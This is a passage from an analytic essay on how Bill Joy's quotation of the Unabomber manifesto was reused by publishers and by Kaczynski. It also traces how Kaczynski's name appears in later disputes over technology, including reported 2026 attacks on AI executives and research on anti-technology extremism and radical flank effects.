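Butler is closer to Kaczynski's passage. In "Darwin Among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, he wrote that people were becoming more subservient to machines every day and would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Kaczynski's passage ends with almost the same comparison. Butler also anticipated the line about switching the machines off when he wrote that if people could no longer get rid of their machines, that proved they were already slaves. Joy must have known at least the title of Butler's letter, because he quotes from George Dyson's history of such ideas, which is named after it.

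Butler was at least half joking, however, and he was writing in the age of steam. He also recommended destroying every machine at once, so quoting him would still have linked Joy to the Luddites. Joy could also have quoted E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops." Its characters live underground and depend on a vast machine that nobody fully understands, and they die when it breaks down. But Forster does not explain step by step how people would come to accept such a life.

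Using these writers instead would have lost Joy a version that is short, in plain, modern English, and clearly about computers. He would also have lost the surprise of revealing who wrote it, which made readers ask whether hating an author is a good reason to reject an argument. And if he had presented the idea as Butler's and never mentioned Kaczynski, he would have misled his readers more seriously than he did by withholding Kaczynski's name for three paragraphs.

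Joy could have avoided most of these problems by quoting Butler on the horses and dogs, explaining the drift into dependence in his own words, and saying in a sentence that he had first met the argument in the Unabomber manifesto. Kaczynski would have received a mention instead of most of a page, and nobody could have mistaken his prose for Joy's, though the essay's opening would have been duller.

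## How did Kaczynski and his publishers use Joy's essay?

Joy's essay brought Kaczynski new readers in 2000, and a publisher later used Joy's name to attract more. In 2010 Feral House, a small press in Port Townsend, Washington, published Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery*, a collection of his essays and letters that includes the manifesto. In a note at the front, the publisher lists his crimes, including the three killings, and says it does not mean to justify them but finds "a great deal of legitimate thought" in the book. It adds that "technophiles like Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy also expressed their regard" for Kaczynski's writing, and quotes Joy's essay as evidence.

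### The altered quotation

The quotation differs from what Joy wrote in several places:

| Joy's essay, in order | Feral House's quotation |
|---|---|
| Joy is "no apologist" for Kaczynski, who killed three people and maimed Joy's friend David Gelernter | Missing |
| Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target | The same; the quotation begins here |
| Kaczynski's actions were "murderous" and, in Joy's view, "criminally insane" | Missing, with no ellipsis |
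| Kaczynski is clearly a Luddite, but saying so does not dismiss his argument | The same, followed by an ellipsis where nothing is missing |
| Joy saw some merit in the reasoning "in this single passage" | Joy saw some merit in the reasoning "in [Kaczynski's writing]" |
| Joy felt compelled to confront it, and compared it to the overuse of antibiotics and DDT | Missing, with no ellipsis |
| Joy began showing the quotation to friends and watching their reactions | The same |

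The bracketed words distort the quotation most. Editors usually add brackets to make a quotation clearer, for example by replacing "he" with a name, but these turn Joy's limited praise of three paragraphs into praise of Kaczynski's writing in general. Readers would naturally apply that praise to the book they were holding, although Kaczynski wrote much of it years after Joy's essay appeared. Without the sentence about murder, Joy also seems to go straight from fearing Kaczynski to respecting his argument, and sounds like a potential victim whom Kaczynski had won over. Feral House had described the killings a few lines earlier, but it left out Joy's opinion of them.

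The publisher names Kurzweil first but does not quote him. It could have quoted him verbatim, because he had written that Kaczynski makes "a compelling case" about the damage done by industrialization.

There is no evidence that Kaczynski approved the quotation. In an author's note dated December 8, 2009, he says he has no control over the cover or the advertising, expects to find the promotion offensive, and dislikes the new title. He cooperated because he wanted a corrected text in print. Éditions Xenia, a Swiss publisher, had published the first edition in 2008, with only 400 copies in English, and Kaczynski complained that it was "riddled with errors." Xenia did not mention Joy in its disclaimer.

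### Joy as a witness

Kaczynski himself used Joy's essay more accurately. In the foreword, he sums up his writings in four main claims and cites Joy only for the first, that technological progress will end in disaster.

To show that this "is not an eccentric opinion," he names three people who fear where technology is leading: Joy, the British astronomer Martin Rees, and Richard Posner, a conservative American judge. He points out that none of them is a radical, and adds that Joy and Rees have devoted their lives to technology and would hardly fear it without good reason.

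This is a reasonable kind of evidence, since Joy designed computers and had less motive than Kaczynski to exaggerate their dangers. But it does not support the whole claim. Kaczynski says that disaster "will certainly result" from continued progress, whereas Joy wrote his essay because he thought people could still prevent it. According to a book review that Kaczynski cites in one of his letters, Rees thought civilization had no better than an even chance of surviving the century, which is alarming but far from certain disaster.

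Kaczynski says that Joy, Rees and Posner fear that machines will replace people, but he does not mention that Joy took part of his own argument from the manifesto. To that extent, Kaczynski was citing one of his own readers as proof that other people agreed with him. Joy's fear of engineered germs and self-copying machines came from elsewhere.

Kaczynski's second claim, that only a collapse can prevent a greater disaster, rests on his view that nobody can control technology's overall development. He again says that this is not an eccentric opinion, but now he cites Karl Marx and the Mexican thinker Samuel Ramos as well as Ellul and Butler. He could not have cited Joy in support, because relinquishment depends on the opposite view, and Joy's inspections and code of ethics will fail if Kaczynski is right. On Joy's view, a collapse is unnecessary and would itself be the kind of catastrophe he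 was trying to prevent.

### What Kaczynski thought of the essay

In the foreword, Kaczynski doesn't hint that he had a low opinion of Joy's essay. In 2004 David Skrbina, who taught philosophy at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, sent him a copy and asked what he thought. *The Road to Revolution* (Kaczynski, 2008), the first edition of the collection, includes his reply of August 29. He wrote that he had read the essay soon after it came out. He already knew about most of the dangers but found the additional details useful, and he thought the essay should help persuade people that even a "distinguished technophile" was scared.

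Otherwise he was "unimpressed." He assumed that Joy understood the technology, but thought his understanding of people and societies was "at a naive level." His examples were Joy's hope that scientists would adopt a code of ethics and report wrongdoing even if they suffered for it, and the Dalai Lama's advice about love and compassion. He wrote that this part "would be funny if what is at stake weren't so desperately serious."

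Kaczynski was attacking the weakest part of Joy's proposal, the code of ethics. Joy had said that checking compliance would require this code in addition to inspections. In his assessment, Kaczynski doesn't discuss the inspections or mention that Joy had quoted him.

Kaczynski gave a better reason for doubting Joy in a letter that October. He argued that societies whose practices make them more powerful tend to replace weaker ones, or the weaker ones adopt the same practices to survive. A country that gave up a powerful technology would therefore probably lose out to one that kept it. But he admitted that people can sometimes change what makes a country successful. Western European countries now agree that war among themselves is unacceptable, and any country that started one would have to fight all the others, so being warlike has become a disadvantage there. Kaczynski said that efforts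 to end war elsewhere had made little progress, but he thought it conceivable that a worldwide agreement might work in the same way. Joy's treaties would need this kind of agreement, which Kaczynski's example suggests is very difficult but not impossible.

Skrbina also asked why other rational people were not calling for revolution if the situation was so serious. Kaczynski replied in March 2005 that the danger and revolution were separate questions. On the danger, he cited Joy, Rees, Posner and the writer Jared Diamond, and said that a skeptical colleague of Skrbina's could hardly dismiss them as "raving anarchists."

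He gave six reasons why so few people advocated revolution. It is socially unacceptable and physically risky. People cling to familiar habits and fear losing the technology they depend on. Some expect the system to collapse anyway, and others think nothing can defeat it. He mentioned a woman in Michigan who hated the technological system but wrote to him, after a lightning strike left her without electricity for three weeks, that she "grew to hate the night."

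Some of these six reasons are plausible, but they let Kaczynski treat Joy's fear as evidence while explaining away Joy's failure to support a revolution. None of them allows for someone who considers a revolution and rejects it because it would kill too many people.

Kaczynski was less worried than Joy about the next few decades. In April 2005 he wrote that he doubted a worldwide physical disaster was so close, because similar warnings in the 1960s had mostly been wrong. He blamed those warnings on "leftish types" looking for reasons to attack society. But he thought Joy and Rees were unlikely to exaggerate the dangers of technology because they were so committed to it, so perhaps he was the naive one. This suggests that he took their fear seriously and wasn't just using it as propaganda.

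### Kurzweil as an opponent

Kaczynski had less respect for Kurzweil, who had printed the passage before Joy did. In July 2005, after reading Kurzweil's essay "Promise and Peril," he told Skrbina that Kurzweil was "more of a showman than a serious thinker." Kurzweil had claimed that evolution always advances exponentially. Kaczynski, a former mathematician, objected that the claim means little without a quantity to measure, and he asked what numbers Kurzweil would assign to fish, reptiles and mammals.

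Kurzweil had also cited a life expectancy of 33 to 35 years in preindustrial Sweden. Kaczynski took Rousseau's figure that half of French children died before the age of eight, and assumed that they died at three on average. For the overall average to be 34, the other half must have lived to 65 on average, since (3 + 65) / 2 = 34. He called this a crude estimate, and it combines data from two countries, but it shows how deaths in early childhood can make adult lives look shorter than they were.

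Kurzweil had asked whether people with cancer should be told that research on new treatments was ending. Kaczynski answered that modern life caused much of the cancer, and that it would be "senseless" to risk the world's future to prolong patients' lives. Later in the letter, Kaczynski, who had already bombed scientists, asked about the scientists promoting technological growth and the people funding them: "Are they criminals? Should they be punished?" He does not answer these questions in the printed letter.

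*The techies' wet-dreams* (Kaczynski, 2016), an excerpt from his book *Anti-Tech Revolution*, is a more general attack on people who expect technology to make them immortal. Its main examples are Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly, the Wired editor who had once called Kaczynski "one of us." Joy is not part of the argument.

The people Kaczynski calls techies hope to preserve their bodies indefinitely, merge with machines or copy their minds into computers. He grants for the sake of argument that this may become possible, but thinks competition will ruin their hopes. He argues that governments, companies and other organizations survive by serving their own interests. They look after old and disabled people now because they need everyone else's work, and the workers would resent a system that discarded people. Once machines can do the necessary work more cheaply, organizations that still support people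 will lose to those that don't. People who merge with machines would keep their human parts only while those parts were useful enough to justify keeping, and would eventually lose love and compassion.

This changes the argument that Kurzweil and Joy had reprinted. In 1995 Kaczynski thought a humane elite might act as good shepherds to everyone else. Now he expects competition to eliminate humans, "elite or not." His new account is closer to Moravec's and resembles the one Kulveit and colleagues later gave in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It also requires machines only to make better technical decisions than people, not to do everything better. But his evidence that organizations are already becoming more callous is weak. He cites cuts in pensions and benefits in the United States and Europe, but governments also make such cuts because of debt and aging populations.

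Kaczynski compares the techies' beliefs to a religion, which he calls "Technianity." The Singularity, the point at which technological progress is supposed to become explosive, takes the place of Judgment Day, and the techies are the chosen few who will live forever.

### Barriot and Skrbina

Patrick Barriot, a French doctor and former army colonel, used Joy's essay more aggressively than Kaczynski did. The title of his afterword to the 2008 edition, "Why the Future Needs Ted Kaczynski," reverses Joy's. Barriot writes that Joy, "a renowned scientist," had shown that Kaczynski's arguments were relevant. He describes Kaczynski's violence as self-defense against a threatening system, and asks why society condemns a revolutionary who kills one industrialist but often excuses an industrialist who knowingly exposes thousands of workers to lung cancer. Joy, who had condemned the bombings, would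 have rejected the case Barriot used him to support. Xenia said that the afterwords did not represent its views or Kaczynski's, and Feral House left Barriot's out in 2010.

Skrbina also wrote an afterword, which became the introduction to the 2010 edition. He does not mention Joy or Kurzweil in it, but he defends much the same principle as Joy, that Kaczynski's arguments are "none the weaker" for coming from a prison cell. He presents Kaczynski as the latest in a line of critics of technology that goes back to Lao Tzu and Plato.

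Skrbina reduces Kaczynski's case to five steps, which begin with human evolution and end with the need to bring down the system. He calls the logic "sound" but says readers can challenge any of the premises. Joy's essay challenges the fourth premise, that reform cannot work, because relinquishment is a reform.

Skrbina calls Kaczynski's tactics "deplorable," but he also makes an excuse for him that Joy did not. He describes how hikers and the Forest Service encroached on the cabin, calls this "a kind of war," and says that Kaczynski "began to defend himself."

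### Did Joy make Kaczynski respectable?

Critics had reason to fear that Kaczynski's supporters would use Joy's essay to make him look respectable. Feral House printed an altered quotation from Joy, with his name, before Kaczynski's text, and Barriot treated the essay as confirmation of Kaczynski's ideas. Joy could hardly have prevented this, because he had clearly condemned the bombings and the publisher removed the condemnation. If he had answered the Kaczynski passage at length, his words would have been harder to present as praise, but an editor willing to change them could probably still have done it.

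Kaczynski's foreword supports the critics less. In it, he relies on Joy's fear of technology rather than on Joy's having quoted him, and he uses Rees and Posner the same way. He could have cited Joy even if Joy had never mentioned the manifesto.

It is also unclear how much respect Kaczynski gained. Nearly 20 years after Joy's essay, *The Unabomber's Ethics* pointed out that academic philosophers had still paid Kaczynski little attention. The main exception, Skrbina, had corresponded with him for years and helped get his book published.

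## How has the link with terrorism been used in later disputes over restraining technology?

People have continued to bring up Kaczynski in arguments about technology long after Joy's essay faded from the news, though few of them mention Joy. Some have used Kaczynski's name to discredit their opponents, as George Gilder and Richard Vigilante did to Joy in 2001. Others have praised his foresight. Since a run of attacks in 2025 and 2026, researchers have studied him as the forerunner of a growing kind of terrorism.

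### A billboard outside Chicago

The crudest use of Kaczynski against an opponent came in the dispute over climate change, where the technologies at issue burn fossil fuels. On May 3, 2012, the Heartland Institute, a libertarian think tank, put his mug shot on an electronic billboard beside an expressway outside Chicago, with the words "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heartland Institute's digital billboards make bombastic comparisons*, Heartland was promoting a climate conference it was about to hold in the city.

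Heartland planned to follow Kaczynski with Charles Manson, Osama bin Laden and Fidel Castro. The Legal Planet blog post *Murderers, Tyrants, Global Warming and the Heartland Institute* (2012) quotes the press release explaining the choice. What "these murderers and madmen have said," Heartland wrote, "differs very little" from what spokespeople for the United Nations and others say.

This was guilt by association, an attempt to discredit a view because someone disreputable shares it. The case was also weaker than the one against Joy, who had chosen to quote Kaczynski and had praised his reasoning. Climate scientists had done neither, and their evidence did not depend on him.

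The billboard lasted about a day. Bangor Daily News' *Plug pulled on controversial global warming billboard* (2012) reported that Heartland's president, Joe Bast, agreed to switch it off after both allies and opponents protested. One climate skeptic had refused to take part in a Heartland event if the campaign went ahead. Bast called the billboard an "experiment."

As a result, the insurer State Farm and the drinks company Diageo cut their ties with Heartland, according to Mongabay's *Heartland Institute losing major corporate sponsors* (2012). Climate Central put the loss at at least $825,000, more than 35 percent of what Heartland had planned to raise from companies that year. All but one of the staff in its Washington office left, and its insurance specialists set up a separate organization, the R Street Institute.

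The estimate of $825,000 came from Forecast the Facts, a group that was urging companies to boycott Heartland, so it had a reason to choose a high number. Scholars and Rogues, a blog critical of the institute, later gave a higher estimate of $1.315 million in *Bast responds to Laden et al's criticism of the Heartland Institute* (2013). But Bast himself told supporters that "we really scramble to make payroll" and asked whether they had a rich uncle, according to Mother Jones' *Heartland Institute in Financial Crisis After Billboard Controversy* (2012). Heartland also claimed 800 new small donors, so the billboard may have appealed to some people. In 2013 Bast was still defending it and denied that it had equated believers in global warming with serial killers.

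Jamie Henn of the climate group 350.org offered a reason for the failure. "We're the mainstream," he told Mongabay, and the radical fringe was whoever put mass murderers on billboards. Heartland had linked Kaczynski to a view that many of its own sponsors held or at least respected. The same tactic might backfire less against a view that fewer people share. Joy's essay played no part in the affair, since drivers could recognize Kaczynski's face without it.

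### Kaczynski and warnings about AI

James Woudhuysen, a design writer who attacked Joy's essay in 2000, is one of the few critics to connect Joy's quotation with later warnings about AI. Prompted by the television drama *Manhunt: Unabomber*, he republished his attack with a new introduction. There he complains that Joy's views "have become completely mainstream" and that everyone from Elon Musk to Stephen Hawking now predicts an "IT Apocalypse." He makes the connection by placing the names close together, but *Tidings of Joy (NOT)* gives no evidence that Musk or Hawking took anything from Joy, let alone from Kaczynski.

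Sagar (2026), in *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism*, attacks rationalism, the habit of following an argument wherever it leads, which he associates with gifted scientists and mathematicians. He thinks something has gone seriously wrong with any worldview that is "only a few premises away from that of the Unabomber."

Sagar introduces Kaczynski through Luigi Mangione, whom police arrested in December 2024 for the killing of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive. Mangione had posted a review of Kaczynski's ideas online in January of that year. In his journals, he criticized Kaczynski for killing indiscriminately, which he thought would put off ordinary people, and favored picking targets more carefully. Sagar concedes that nobody will ever know, probably, how much Kaczynski influenced Mangione.

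People who differ on only a few premises can reach very different conclusions. Joy shared Kaczynski's fear of dependence on machines but proposed treaties instead of a revolution. For the line about premises to be as damning as it sounds, Sagar would need to show that people who share this fear tend to go on to accept the rest of Kaczynski's argument.

### Kevin Kelly agrees with half of it

Kelly, the Wired editor who had called Kaczynski "one of us" in 1995, is a more careful reader of his writing. He posted the essay *The Unabomber Was Right* online in 2009 and reworked it as a chapter of his 2010 book, *What Technology Wants*. He uses the word "technium" for the whole web of technologies that depend on one another, and thinks it has tendencies of its own that nobody chose. He believes Kaczynski saw this more clearly than most people do.

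Kelly quotes several lines from the passage Joy printed, including the one about switching off the machines, and writes that he finds them "hard to argue against." He points out that autopilots already fly planes, that algorithms run communications and electrical grids, and that anyone who wanted to turn off the internet would struggle if other people wanted it on. The internet is his best example, since a pilot can usually take over from an autopilot.

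Kelly does not mention Joy. His text has one of the small wording changes found in Joy's and Kurzweil's versions, so he may have copied it from one of them. But he joins the lines to a paragraph about controlling human behavior that Joy left out, and his interest in Kaczynski goes back to 1995, so he probably did not learn of the manifesto from Joy.

Kelly nevertheless rejects the claim that technology takes away freedom. He thinks it opens up more choices than it closes off. His evidence is that people all over the world leave mountain shacks much like Kaczynski's and move to cities, knowing that they are giving up clean air and the support of their families. He adds that Kaczynski's prison cell was larger and cleaner than the cabin and had a much better library. Kaczynski had not escaped the system in the cabin, since he filled it with boots, buckets and food from shops, and sometimes rented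 a car to fetch supplies. Kelly writes that the revolution Kaczynski called for would kill billions of people, and that its supporters never describe a life afterward that anyone else would want.

Kelly makes a strong case against the revolution, but his reply on freedom doesn't address the lines he found so hard to refute. A villager's move to the city shows that technology is a good bargain for the villager today, but in Kaczynski's passage people lose control even though every step is a good bargain. *What Tech Wants*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, illustrates this problem with an auditorium. If everyone stands up to see the stage better, they can all end up worse off than if they had stayed seated. The post still agrees with Kelly that technology's gains have so far outweighed harms of this kind.

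Kelly writes in the book that he had read almost everything on the theory of technology and was "utterly dismayed" to find that one of the sharpest analyses came from a terrorist. Some friends advised him not to mention Kaczynski, and some were deeply upset that he did. He quoted the manifesto anyway because Kaczynski often made the case for technology's independence better than Kelly could, and because he had found no better example of the view that the whole system, rather than particular inventions, is to blame. Unlike Joy, he told readers from the start whose words they were reading, and he disputed the manifesto's arguments at length. Even so, Boing Boing (2009), which recommended the essay, had to add an update for commenters who were objecting without having read it.

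A review in American Scientist raised a worry unrelated to Kaczynski's crimes. If technology really has its own agenda, regulating it has little point, and people can only get out of its way or fear it. Kelly, who liked technology, and Kaczynski, who hated it, both left little room for a proposal like Joy's, in which people choose to give up one dangerous technology and keep the others.

### After Kaczynski's death

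When Kaczynski died in June 2023, some writers looked again at his predictions. In an essay published within days, the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi (2023) credits Kaczynski with moments of "striking lucidity." He also quotes Kaczynski's biographer, Alston Chase, who called the manifesto an academic and popular cliché and thought people had ignored it because its ideas were so familiar. If Chase was right, agreeing with parts of the manifesto reveals very little about a person, since much of the educated public already had the same worries.

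The conservative outlet Blaze Media went further in *'Uncle Ted' Kaczynski?*, saying that some people in technology were "rethinking the Unabomber's legacy." Its main example is Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Hammond took the risks of rapid innovation seriously, but thought Kaczynski was wrong to believe that people could force society backward, and said there were "still many degrees of freedom" in how they design technology. One think tank economist is weak evidence of a trend in the industry, and Hammond's position is close to Kelly's.

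Socrates (2025), in *Did the Unabomber See the Singularity Coming?*, asks whether Kaczynski was a murderous neo-Luddite or one of the first people to foresee the dangers of AI, and answers "perhaps both." Socrates quotes the lines that disturbed Joy, condemns the bombings, and traces the idea back to Samuel Butler. Neither this article nor the Blaze article mentions Joy, though he had made the same uneasy discovery a quarter of a century earlier.

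Many readers find Kaczynski on their own. Sagar notes that his manifesto still sells well on Amazon and has thousands of favorable reviews. In November 2026, after the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, one of Kaczynski's letters spread widely online because he had predicted that AI would end mathematics as a human activity. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, believes that Kaczynski is more popular now than when he was sending bombs (Combs, 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*). This popularity can mean anything from jokes about "Uncle Ted" to real sympathy, and it is hard to tell them apart by counting reviews or reposts.

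### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The clearest recent case of violence against an AI company came early on April 10, 2026, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas.

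Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports a further charge of attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he appeared in court again in July, when a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and gives new details about his mental health. The law presumes him innocent.

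According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), officers found Moreno-Gama with a document whose first part was titled "Your Last Warning." The writer argued against AI, called for the killing of AI executives and investors, and admitted trying to kill Altman. OPB quotes a phrase about "our impending extinction" from the complaint. The U.S. attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy.

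In a podcast interview months before the attack, Moreno-Gama described reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had once posted about Kaczynski on the Extropians' list and who warned in *Time* in 2023 that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone. Moreno-Gama said he had hoped Yudkowsky was wrong but found that "very few of his main criticisms ever got refuted." Newswav's *Sam Altman suspect called for 'Luigi'ing some tech CEOs' months before attack* reports that he also talked in the interview about "Luigi'ing" technology executives, an allusion to Mangione. Online he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist," after a war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.

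Kaczynski does not appear in the Justice Department's announcement. He wanted to bring down industrial society because he thought it destroyed freedom, whereas Moreno-Gama's recorded fear was that one technology would kill everybody. Mangione had read Kaczynski, so there may be an indirect link between Kaczynski and Moreno-Gama, but the published evidence does not establish one.

The police investigation was still open in June. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, wrote that officers were looking for a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout, and thought she might have helped him. Fortune (2026) also reported gunshots near Altman's home shortly after the firebombing, though their location alone doesn't establish a motive.

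### Other attacks and plots

*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) discusses the attack on Altman alongside several others. Lubrano finds some coordination among the attackers but thinks it would be misleading to call the incidents a single international campaign.

| Date and place | Target | Reported motive | Does Lubrano report a link with Kaczynski? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Meudon, France | Building site of an AI data center | Anarchists accused the operator of aiding surveillance and the war in Gaza | No |
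| Early 2026, Berlin | Power cables; 45,000 homes lost electricity | An anarchist network opposed fossil fuels and AI's use of power | No |
| April 3, 2026, Rome | Police arrested a man over an alleged plot | Opposition to technological society as a whole | Yes |
| April 6, 2026, Indianapolis | Home of a city councilor | Reported dispute over a data center | No |
| April 7, 2026, Pisa and central France | A technology center under construction, and power facilities supplying arms factories | Anarchists objected to links between research and war | No |
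| April 10, 2026, San Francisco | Altman's home and OpenAI's offices | Fear of human extinction | No |

Kaczynski comes up only in the Roman case. Italian police suspect a 26-year-old of preparing acts of terrorism inspired by Kaczynski. The suspect ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers and allegedly used it to encourage attacks on major institutions. His alleged target was technological society in general, and Lubrano does not report that he singled out an AI company.

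In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 bullets at the home of Ron Gibson, who had backed a plan for a data center in his district. Gibson said he had found a note that read "No data centers." The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a week later that the police had given no details about a suspect or a motive. Given the note, a local dispute is the obvious explanation, and people can object to a nearby data center because of its noise or water use without objecting to technology.

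AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian, has one of the longer lists. It includes two self-described "ecofascists" who attacked a mosque in San Diego and complained about "AI slop," meaning low-quality material made with AI. Because their target was a mosque, counting them as anti-technology terrorists makes the trend look larger and gives little information about the danger to people who work on AI.

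By a strict count, only the attack on Altman and OpenAI in this group was aimed at an AI company's staff. The arson at Meudon was aimed at a building where AI would run. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* is similarly cautious about the cases in San Francisco and Indianapolis, and notes that two incidents do not make a movement.

### Who gets the blame?

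Within days, people were arguing about who had driven Moreno-Gama to violence. Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, a polemic on a political website, blames the people who warn that AI could end the world and calls the violence "the predictable endpoint of a specific ideology." As evidence, it cites Moreno-Gama's reading of Yudkowsky, his posts, and six "community roles" he held in PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. It also quotes an internal OpenAI message about a man from a separate protest group, Stop AI, who had reportedly expressed interest in harming the company's employees.

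Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that both groups condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*, PauseAI acknowledged that he had used its server on Discord, a chat service, but said he had no formal role. His six Discord roles may not contradict this, because a "role" on Discord is a label on a user's account, and members can often pick some of their labels themselves.

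By Moreno-Gama's own account, the warnings influenced him, but that doesn't make the attack predictable. Yudkowsky's article appeared in one of the best-known magazines in the United States, and almost everyone who read it did nothing or acted legally. To turn to violence, a frightened reader must also believe that it would prevent the disaster, a step that Hal Finney left out of his argument against Joy in 2000. Moreno-Gama seems to have believed this, or at least to have hoped that others would follow him. He allegedly wrote that anyone who advocates killing "must lead by example."

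In a public statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI condemned violence against people on any side of the debate about AI and did not use the attack against its critics. Altman called the fear of AI justified, eWeek reported.

The experts whom Combs interviewed put part of the blame on the industry, because they thought that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive could make people desperate. AlterNet repeats a related argument from The Guardian that executives may be radicalizing people with their apocalyptic talk. Critics of the industry and critics of PauseAI both think that frightening predictions can push someone toward violence, and they disagree mainly about whose predictions are to blame.

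The argument about inevitability fits Kaczynski's own reasoning. He thought nobody could steer technology by lawful means and concluded that only revolution was left. An executive who announces that nothing can stop AI is telling frightened people that Kaczynski's premise is true. Joy told them the opposite, and so does PauseAI, which asks them to lobby and demonstrate. But Moreno-Gama had spent time on a server full of people who believed in lawful protest, and it did not satisfy him. "We are close to midnight," he wrote there or in another post, "it's time to actually act." He may have been more impatient with politics than despairing of it.

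### What the researchers recommend

Researchers disagree about how new this violence is. Jordyn Abrams of George Washington University told The Guardian that AI's role as a driver of political violence was "a very new phenomenon." *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, instead stresses continuity. It places Kaczynski in a line that begins with the Luddites in 1811 and continues through the arson of the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental group. Both can be right, since people were hostile to technology long before AI became a target. The article sorts grievances about AI into those about the economy, the power of the state and other institutions, and people's social and personal lives. Someone who has lost a job to AI and someone who fears police surveillance may attack the same building without sharing an ideology.

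In GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), Abrams calls Kaczynski the "ideological forefather" of modern anti-technology extremism. She distinguishes people whose whole aim is to destroy technology, or one technology such as AI, from those who add complaints about technology to another extremist cause. By that test, the mosque attackers belong to the second group.

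Abrams also cites a study of American adults that found "a robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence. This is the nearest thing to a measurement of the danger, but it doesn't show that fear leads people to approve of violence. People who already approve of it may be quicker to see threats, or something else, such as distrust of every institution, may produce both. People who approve of violence in a survey also won't necessarily commit it.

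Lubrano has studied the subject longest and is the most worried about careless comparisons. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), he complains that researchers have often classed even the Unabomber as an environmentalist, when his target was technology. Heartland's billboard exploited the same confusion. Lubrano expects more attacks on companies' staff and buildings, partly because an attack on someone as famous as Altman invites imitation, and he wants companies to protect both better. But he insists that people who ask for regulation and transparency are not extremists, and that officials and companies should talk to them. He thinks that treating their concerns as a security threat would help extremists recruit by confirming their story that the system crushes all opposition.

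This gives people in the industry a practical reason, apart from fairness, not to compare their critics to Kaczynski. But Lubrano does not test this prediction. He points out that nobody has compiled a full database of anti-technology attacks, and that existing databases list them under various headings, such as "left-wing" or "anarchist." He has argued against the United States' new counterterrorism strategy for a related reason. The strategy makes far-left terrorism a priority, but some of the people who attack phone masts are fascists, and the attackers in San Francisco and Indianapolis had no known ties to any network.

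## Does violence by some make others' case for restraint less persuasive?

In Kurzweil's dialogue with Molly, a reader he invented, she thought terrorism discredits the ideas it publicizes, while he thought it can also lead people to consider a milder version of them. Social scientists have tested similar ideas, mostly by studying protest movements. Violence usually reduces support for the group that uses it, but peaceful groups with a related cause sometimes gain from it.

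Sociologists call the influence of radicals' actions on their moderate allies a radical flank effect. Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* defines it as harm or benefit to the moderates' reputation and effectiveness. Whether a group counts as radical depends on how far outsiders consider its aims, language and methods legitimate.

Molly's view matches what psychologists call assimilation, in which people judge moderates by what they know about radicals, as in guilt by association. Violence can also hurt moderates by giving a government an excuse to arrest everyone, or by frightening people away from peaceful marches.

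Kurzweil's view combines two mechanisms, contrast and signaling. A group that lobbies politicians looks more reasonable beside a group that throws stones, and someone who risks prison for a cause presumably cares about it a great deal. Taking that risk is evidence that the person is sincere, but it doesn't show that they are right.

Militancy and violence may have both helped and hurt the American civil rights movement. Haines found that moderate organizations received more money after the rise of Black Power and the urban riots of the 1960s. Omar Wasow, who studied voting in thousands of counties, found that people near violent protests became more likely to vote Republican, while nonviolent protests helped the Democrats. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Chenoweth and Schock (2015) discuss both findings and warn against confusing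 short-term gains, such as donations, with lasting political success.

### Experiments on protest groups

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 people, that tested contrast against assimilation. In the first experiment, participants read about an animal rights group and then about a second, peaceful group, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the first group's methods and aims separately. The group either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, doused meat trucks with blood and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. It wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals for food.

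The other experiment used the same design with climate groups. Here the radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

In both experiments, radical methods made people like the radical group less and the peaceful group slightly more. Average support for the peaceful group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, which used a different scale. Each increase is small, about 0.14 standard deviations. A randomly chosen participant who had read about radical methods would support the peaceful group more than a randomly chosen participant from the other condition about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the methods made no difference. In the animal rights experiment, radical methods reduced support for the radical group by about four times as much as they raised support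 for the peaceful group.

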